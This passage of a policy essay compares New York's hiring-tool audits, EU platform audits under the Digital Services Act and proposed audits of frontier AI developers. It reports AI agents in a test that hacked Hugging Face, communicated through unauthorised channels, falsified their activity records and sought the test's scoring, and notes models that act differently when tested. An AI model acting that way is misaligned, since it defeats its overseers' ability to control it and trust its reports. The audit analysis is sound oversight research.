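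Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, even if the provider did not intend this. Testing through an employer's account does not help if the test CVs look artificial. A better test would use real applications from employers' records, with plausible substitutes for the applicants' names and contact details.

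## What mandatory audits of algorithms have produced

New York City and the European Union require some companies to have their algorithms audited every year. Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to New York employers that use software to choose between candidates for jobs or promotions. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

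| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers and employment agencies that use a covered hiring tool | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Who does it | An independent auditor with no financial stake, usually hired by the employer | An independent organisation that the platform chooses and pays |
| Criteria | Selection rates by sex, race and both combined, with no pass mark | The Act's duties for platforms, plus any codes of conduct the platform has signed |
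| Access | Whatever the employer holds and the tool's vendor agrees to supply | A legal right to relevant data, premises and answers to questions |
| Who sees the result | The public, on the employer's website | The Commission and a national authority in full, and the public with confidential parts removed |
| What follows | No duty to fix or stop using a biased tool | The platform must act on the recommendations or explain why it will not |

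As written, Article 37 meets all three tests for a supplement to public enforcement. Local Law 144 fails the second because it doesn't require anyone to send the audit to the city.

### How New York measures bias

Suppose a New York employer uses the CV tool to decide whom to interview. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, explain how the auditor turns these rates into an impact ratio:

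impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of people in each group who score above the median. The following example uses invented figures.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.93 |
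| Black men | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.67 |

The impact ratio is 0.89 for all women and 0.83 for all Black applicants. The tool's low selection rate for Black women appears only in the combined categories, which the law also requires. The sample is small, though, and if the tool had selected four more Black women, their ratio would have been 0.80.

That figure matters because under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants further investigation. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not adopt the threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, at least until someone brought a case under another law. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would not have helped the applicants who allege that Workday's software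 discriminates by age.

### Employers decide whether they are covered

The law covers a tool only if it uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer does one of three things with the tool's score or ranking:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement

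Each of these depends on how the employer makes decisions, which an outsider cannot see. Two employers could use the same version of the CV tool, and only the one that gave the tool's ranking more weight than any other factor would need an audit. The other could say that its recruiters gave interviews equal weight. It would not have to report this to the city or justify it to applicants, who have no formal way to challenge it.

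Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Campaign groups had warned of this during the public consultation and asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test. Industry groups defended the test, and the city kept it.

### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

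In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and for the notices that employers must give applicants. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

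These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a covered tool, might be unaware of the law, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also be hiding an audit or have posted one where nobody can find it. Employers may also send notices to applicants by email or post, and the students would not have seen these because they did not apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied.

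The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 10 per cent did, about 39 needed an audit and nearly half of them published one. If 80 per cent did, about 313 needed an audit and only 6 per cent published one. Both estimates assume that every employer that published an audit was required to, which is doubtful, since one posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt.

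When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law caused this change, but it is not clear that the change helped applicants, because no law requires the employer to measure the bias of the recruiters who replaced the software.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The law was only a few months old at the time of the search, and a later search might have found more audits.

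### Why the published results look so good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, possibly most, would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although they could not establish why.

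An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, while publishing evidence of bias could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more. Some lawyers may well advise their clients to risk the fine. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, even if every auditor calculated them correctly.

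Some audits also rested on weak data. Employers must obtain the audit, but their software vendors often hold the records, and the law does not require vendors to share them. Auditors described long negotiations and confidentiality agreements that kept data from them. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. An auditor pointed out that the rules contain so little about sampling that a dishonest auditor could pick only the rows that made a client look good.

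Auditors also disagreed about what independence meant. Some sold advice to the companies they audited, while others thought that anyone who did so should not be called an auditor. A few employers had asked another department of their own company to do the audit. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids misleading ratios based on a handful of people, but it removed a fifth of the ratios in the published reports, most of them for indigenous groups.

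### The State Comptroller's review

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in the audit, which was published in December 2025.

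The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's article. If all 17 were real breaches, the department detected about 6 per cent of the breaches at companies it had examined. Its chance of detecting a breach at a randomly chosen employer must have been far lower.

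The department relied on complaints and received only two in two years. Misrouted calls were part of the reason. Only three of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools reached the right place. But even if three quarters of real complaints were also misrouted, two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts. Most applicants presumably never learned that a tool had ranked them. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), reported that the department struggled most with employers that disclosed nothing, which are the ones an enforcer most needs to find.

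The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better call handling and more careful reviews should help, but Wright and colleagues note that the law gives the department no power to seek evidence on its own initiative. Even a careful review of an employer's website does not show how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

### The rules for platform audits

The EU's platform audits start from a much stronger legal position. Everyone knows which companies must be audited, because the Commission designates them by name. The auditor must have expertise in the subject and may not take a fee that depends on the result. It may not have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit and must promise not to sell any in the year after. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

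The Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. An auditor has to reach a "reasonable level of assurance" about each duty, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. It may test the platform's internal controls, examine the results directly, or do both. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists the three possible opinions on each duty:

- Positive: the platform complied.
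- Positive with comments: it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks it used.
- Negative: it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion on a duty must explain why. The platform then has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations, or why it won't.

The platform also tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. This is reasonable for a duty with an obvious measure, such as how quickly the platform answers complaints. It is riskier for the duties in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to children, elections and fundamental rights. The law does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the platform can end up supplying the standard for its own audit.

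### The first two rounds of verdicts

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in both rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so the analysis partly covers its own work.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
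| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services met most of their duties but still failed overall, because failing one duty means failing overall. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish careless platforms from careful ones. Auditors were also inconsistent in how they reached it. In 2025, the auditor of X (formerly Twitter) gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

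The fall in negative opinions from 11 to 6 per cent may overstate the improvement. The three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor reaches no conclusion on a duty that previously received a negative opinion, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The 2025 figures also include four services that were not in the first round.

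Auditors were much more willing to fault platforms on specific duties than on vague ones. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell that person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of the opinions on this duty were negative. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5 per cent were negative, 45 per cent were positive with comments, and auditors reached no conclusion in 18 per cent of cases. Platforms are probably not that much better at assessing systemic risks than at sending notifications.

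Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports from the first round of audits, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG, and concluded that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a procedure. For example, a platform must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had an assessment. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise criticises auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law.

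The auditors had some excuse, since nobody had audited such duties before and the Commission had given them few benchmarks. An auditor of the CV tool's risk management would face much the same difficulty today because the relevant standard is still unfinished.

Better risk assessment procedures may not mean that a platform handles risks better. KPMG found that these procedures had matured by 2025. But Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared how the platforms' own reports dealt with threats to elections and public debate, and found no meaningful change between the two rounds. Both could be right, because a company can formalise its procedure and still reach the same conclusions.

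### Auditors that decline to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was already investigating. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors not to reach a conclusion in many such cases, because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen.

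That is a reason for caution, but auditors never see all the evidence, and they could give an opinion on what they have seen and note that the Commission may know more. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Daniel Holznagel, a legal scholar, has questioned whether the law permits these refusals. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not addressed the question.

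FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, did give opinions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never provided it. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk and had not considered that the remaining posts might increase it.

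X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired BDO, which followed the industry advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so the next report left out the critical findings without X having to fix anything.

Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Companies may do this for good reasons, and some EU rules require it, so the change does not prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor. But other auditors can see that FTI lost X as a client, and those that want to keep their own clients may become more lenient as a result.

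FTI has kept one client whose compliance it criticized. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. Some platforms had not yet published their 2026 documents at the start of December, so it is too early to tally the results of the third round.

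The new reports show one change that should make auditing easier. Most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines on protecting children online that the Commission published in July 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* points out that the guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the platform did not write. A determined auditor could manage without them, since FTI's first negative opinion on Pornhub covered a period mostly before they existed.

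### Audits beside the Commission's findings

Where the Commission has reached its own conclusions about a platform, they provide a rough check on the auditor.

| Service | What the auditor concluded | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | No opinion on systemic-risk duties (2024) | Fined it €550 million over those duties (July 2026) |
| X | Negative on some systemic-risk duties (2024), then no conclusion (2025) | Fined it €120 million over transparency duties (December 2025) |
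| TikTok | No opinion on systemic-risk duties (2024) | Accepted binding commitments on advertising (2025), then made a preliminary finding of a breach (November 2026) |
| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | Fined it €200 million (2026) |

AliExpress is the clearest comparison. The Commission found that it had done too little to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, and imposed the largest fine so far under the Act (Corder 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company had underestimated the problem by relying on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation work (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). An auditor with access to the company's data could plausibly have noticed this. KPMG, which did the first audit, gave no opinion on the duty but recommended a clearer policy on when to do extra risk assessments. AliExpress disputes the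 size of the fine and points to its improvements.

The European Commission fined X over different duties from the ones FTI had criticised it on. The Commission's investigation of X over systemic risks was still open at the time, so the fine neither confirms nor refutes FTI's findings. The Commission announced its preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026, and TikTok can still contest it.

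Auditors can also disagree with the Commission about which companies warrant scrutiny. In May 2025 the Commission opened investigations into how several pornography sites, including Pornhub and Stripchat, protected children, though an investigation is not a finding of guilt. Stripchat received the only fully positive audit in that year's round. The contrast between that audit and FTI's view of Pornhub suggests that the result may depend as much on the choice of auditor as on the site's conduct.

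None of these cases shows that an audit led to a penalty. The Commission bases its decisions on its own investigations, and it fined Temu even though Temu had published no audit by the previous December. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, three of which had ended. Audits may have helped officials choose what to ask, but nobody outside the Commission can tell whether they did.

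### AI systems inside platforms

The audits now also matter for AI law because they are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems inside very large platforms. The Commission staff who review the audits may ask the AI Office for its opinion. The European Parliament and Council applied the same rule to AI systems that are themselves very large platforms or search engines.

The Commission has now designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and its additional duties begin at the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The first audit can take a year and its publication up to three more months, so the first report may not appear until early 2028.

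This entry point can be weak. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but, as Scott and Jahangir found, treated them mostly as content that people make elsewhere and then post on X. If X's auditor again declines to judge duties under investigation, the AI Office will learn little about Grok from the audit and will have to investigate for itself.

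### Where better auditors would have helped

New York's law achieved so little mainly because employers that considered themselves exempt published nothing, and those with bad results could hide them. Auditors also made mistakes, such as guessing applicants' sex. Perfectly honest and skilled auditors would have made the published impact ratios more reliable, but they could not have made more employers publish.

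A better city department could have caught most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff found, but the law would still have let employers judge whether they are covered. Lawmakers could fix much of this if they defined covered tools by what the software does and required employers to register them. Auditors could then send every result to the department, including the bad ones. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will provide part of this for the CV tool, though the provider may still conclude that its tool is not high-risk.

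In the EU, honest and skilled auditors would have made a bigger difference, because the platforms could not claim to be exempt, the auditors had a right to the evidence, and the reports went to an authority that could fine the platforms up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission lacked a clear independent judgement on the hardest duties, and it is partly responsible for that. It could have told auditors that an open investigation does not excuse them from giving an opinion, and published benchmarks earlier.

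### What the missing comparison groups hide

Neither record shows whether mandatory audits made algorithms fairer or safer. The Gujarat study compared plants under the new audit rules with similar plants under the old ones. New York had no such comparison group because its law applied to all covered employers at once, and nobody had measured their tools beforehand. An improvement in the published ratios from one year to the next could mean that the tools became fairer or that employers became more selective about what they published.

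The platform audits also lack a comparison group, because every service above 45 million users must be audited. Researchers could compare platforms just above and just below that threshold, but those above it also have to assess systemic risks and answer directly to the Commission. Any difference could come from those duties rather than the audit.

Both governments could still collect better evidence. The Commission could have a second auditor repeat part of the work in a random sample of audits, which would at least show how often two auditors agree. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. That study would be far more informative about hiring if it obtained selection rates from employers that have never published an audit.

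## Audits of frontier AI developers

New York's employers and the EU's largest platforms had to arrange audits of systems already in use. But a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, can do harm with a model it has never sold. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an auditor who examined only OpenAI's products would have had no reason to look at those models.

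### Why the auditor has to look at the whole company

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for third-party audits of frontier AI developers. Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models.

The proposal defines a frontier audit as one in which outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. It excludes companies that only build on someone else's model, as the CV tool's provider probably does, though that provider would benefit from an audit of the underlying model.

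The auditor would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. This is reassuring about known problems, but a public database cannot include incidents that companies did not disclose.

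An audit can be right about the system it examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. A developer also has research models, previews for partners and special versions for particular customers, some with fewer safeguards.
- The company changes something around the model, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool, and the audit no longer describes what people use.
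- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when other software splits the request into small steps.
- The company guards the wrong door. Safeguards on a public service achieve little if a thief can copy the model from the training computers and run it without them.

They therefore want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. They include hardware because a full account of how the company used its computers could reveal an undisclosed training run or internal use. Governance covers who makes safety decisions and what pressures they face. This evidence also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

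### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude | What could remain hidden | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | There are no glaring problems in this system | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
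| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on one or more systems, repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff | The company tested and released the system as it said it did | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Stays for years, with full access to models and the right to examine anything | There were no large undisclosed training runs, and most corner-cutting would have come to light | Rigged monitoring, collusion and tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
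| AAL-4, very high | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but largely assumes the company is not lying. At AAL-3, the auditor starts to test that assumption, and someone other than the auditee has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

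A level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so a company could receive an AAL-3 report concluding, with high confidence, that its safeguards are poor. The levels are easy to misread, and a developer that advertised "AAL-3" on its website without the report's conclusion would be telling customers very little about its safeguards.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It rates the best practice in late 2025 as AAL-1. One of its few examples is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Three of the proposal's authors work at METR, so they have an interest in how that review is rated. The proposal acknowledges that some other professions would not count such brief work as an audit.

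Most outside evaluation fell well short of even that standard. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary customers and tested a model once, under a confidential contract. Some developers did not name their evaluators. Few outsiders examined how a company made its safety decisions, which is a large part of what a frontier audit is meant to cover.

### Cost, people and criteria

Cost is the weakest of the common objections. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. A start-up that trains a powerful model before it has any customers would find the fee much harder to bear.

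The shortage of auditors is more serious, though how serious depends on how ambitious the audits are. If a year of a specialist's time costs $200,000, a $1 million audit pays for five person-years, and auditing six companies a year would take 30 specialists. That is probably manageable for AAL-2, even though Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small. Finding several separate teams for each company, as AAL-4 requires, would be much harder, especially without anyone who recently worked there or owns its shares.

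I think the lack of settled criteria is the strongest objection. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy but set few rules for how strict it must be. An auditor could find that a company fully complies with a policy that permits almost anything, and a company that fails could rewrite its policy instead of improving its conduct. The platform auditors had a similar problem when they had to use benchmarks the platforms supplied.

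Auditors can avoid much of this problem by verifying factual claims. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, followed its own release procedure, and submitted for testing the same model that customers use, all without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Early audits could focus on these questions, and auditors could state in their reports that they did not judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

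Setting audit criteria also creates a problem, because a developer can train its models to pass a known test. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the general goals and letting auditors change the methods. An oversight body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would inspect the auditors' work.

Advocates of third-party audits want private organisations to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology, and because a government that did all the auditing would hold great power over AI. Yet their main evidence that outside testing makes models safer comes from public institutes in Britain and the United States, which found faults that developers fixed before release. A well-funded public body can evidently do some of this testing.

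### What developers must do and what they have promised

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an outside check. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for "systemic risks", such as loss of human control or help with biological weapons.

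Under the Code, a developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the developer decide who is suitable. Evaluating a model is also narrower than auditing a company. The Code's coverage of risks is stronger. Brundage and colleagues find that it fully covers three of their four kinds of risk and partly covers the fourth, harms that come from people's relationships with AI.

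California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the company must disclose the extent of third-party involvement when it reports on new models. A company could probably comply by disclosing that it used no third parties. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

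SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, because the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A developer could therefore have a serious incident during testing without having to report it to the state.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Like SB 53, it lets developers decide whether to commission outside audits.

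Congress has considered going further. A Senate bill from September 2025 would have the Department of Energy, rather than a third-party auditor, test advanced AI systems and would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refuse. The Great American AI Act, the draft bill with licensed verifiers, would require independent audits. Federal audit requirements were still proposals when Goyal and colleagues wrote in late November 2026. Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

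In the meantime, six companies have made a promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now represented by SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company sets internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
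2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This structure is reasonable, and it covers a company's conduct during training, which product rules mostly don't cover. But it creates no legal duty. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

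The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by the same date. Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

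| Arrangement | Outside check | Who may do it | Access | Who sees the findings | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | People with relevant expertise and good information security | Whatever is adequate for the evaluation | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary | None in the Code, but fines under the AI Act |
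| SB 53 | None required | No rule | No rule | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | None required | No rule | No rule | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Assessment of internal controls | No rule | No rule | A committee of the company's board | None |

A three-week test by a firm that helped design the controls could therefore satisfy the accord, just as an AAL-2 audit could. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord also fails the second test for a supplement to public enforcement, because the findings go to the board and no authority has a right to see them.

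The companies could fix much of this by agreeing, in the contracts they are now negotiating, to publish the auditor's name, the audit's scope and its assurance level. Some firms that assess AI products already combine an audit of a company's controls with technical tests. Desai cites a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute and an AI insurance company, under which testers return every quarter.

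### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what its AI agents had done. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the conditions they worked under.

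OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded the subjects a regulator would probably have started with: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes were adequate.

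| Condition | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Time | Two days at the end of July, then two further visits of two days each in August |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The main model involved | No queries |
| Payment | None, but computing credits worth about $400,000 |
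| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could not query it or run experiments, such as changing the task or instructions to see how it behaved. Restricting access was a defensible precaution because the model had just taken part in an attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

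METR nevertheless found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had also falsified small parts of their own activity records. OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found instead that they seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored.

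The extra visits let the investigators correct a mistake that an auditor with a fixed two-day appointment would have published. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was incomplete and received a much broader one on the third visit. They discovered only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name.

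They also tested whether the larger set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had sent well over 95 per cent of the messages. Any auditor could use this method, but because OpenAI supplied both sets of records, it would not detect whether a company had removed the same agents from both.

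There was so much evidence that the investigators had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR found no sign that the model had lied but was not confident it would have caught a lie. Under the protocol by Ghanem and Al-Bander, using the audited company's own model would give the whole investigation the lowest grade. That seems too harsh for work that uncovered so much, but it would have been useful to check a sample of the evidence with another company's model.

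OpenAI's right to redact had a limited effect on METR's report. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement takes little effort and lets readers know whether they are missing something important, so every contract for a frontier audit should allow one.

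METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

The investigation was not strictly an audit, because it did not assess OpenAI's conduct against stated criteria. It also does not fully match any of the assurance levels, since the investigators saw more of the models' reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor normally would but had far less time and a narrower scope. The computing credits alone were worth about as much as the published cost estimates for an entire AAL-1 audit, so those estimates may be too low for incidents on this scale.

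One reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law to compel it if companies would not agree. The comparison is apt because the board can demand evidence and publishes its findings without the airline's approval.

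According to The Decoder, METR proposes a milder approach in which companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. That would be an improvement, but the company would decide which incidents are serious. An authority could make that decision instead, and could order the company to preserve the model so that investigators can query it under supervision.

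### Evaluators inside the company

Some researchers would like evaluators to work inside a developer for months or years, with access close to that of its own staff. Goyal and colleagues place this at one end of a range, where a few embedded evaluators see a great deal. At the other end are many outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for embedding evaluators. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that since at least May 2026 the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised ways of communicating with one another. An embedded evaluator who talked informally with those researchers in June might have learned of this a month before the attack, while an outside auditor would have needed to know what to ask. Embedded evaluators could also follow internal models as they change, which is why the AAL-3 proposal has a lead auditor stay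 for several years.

But the researchers already knew about the behaviour, and the attack happened anyway. Another person's knowing about it would have helped only if that person could have persuaded someone to act. An evaluator whose contract forbids contact with outsiders may be unable to persuade anyone.

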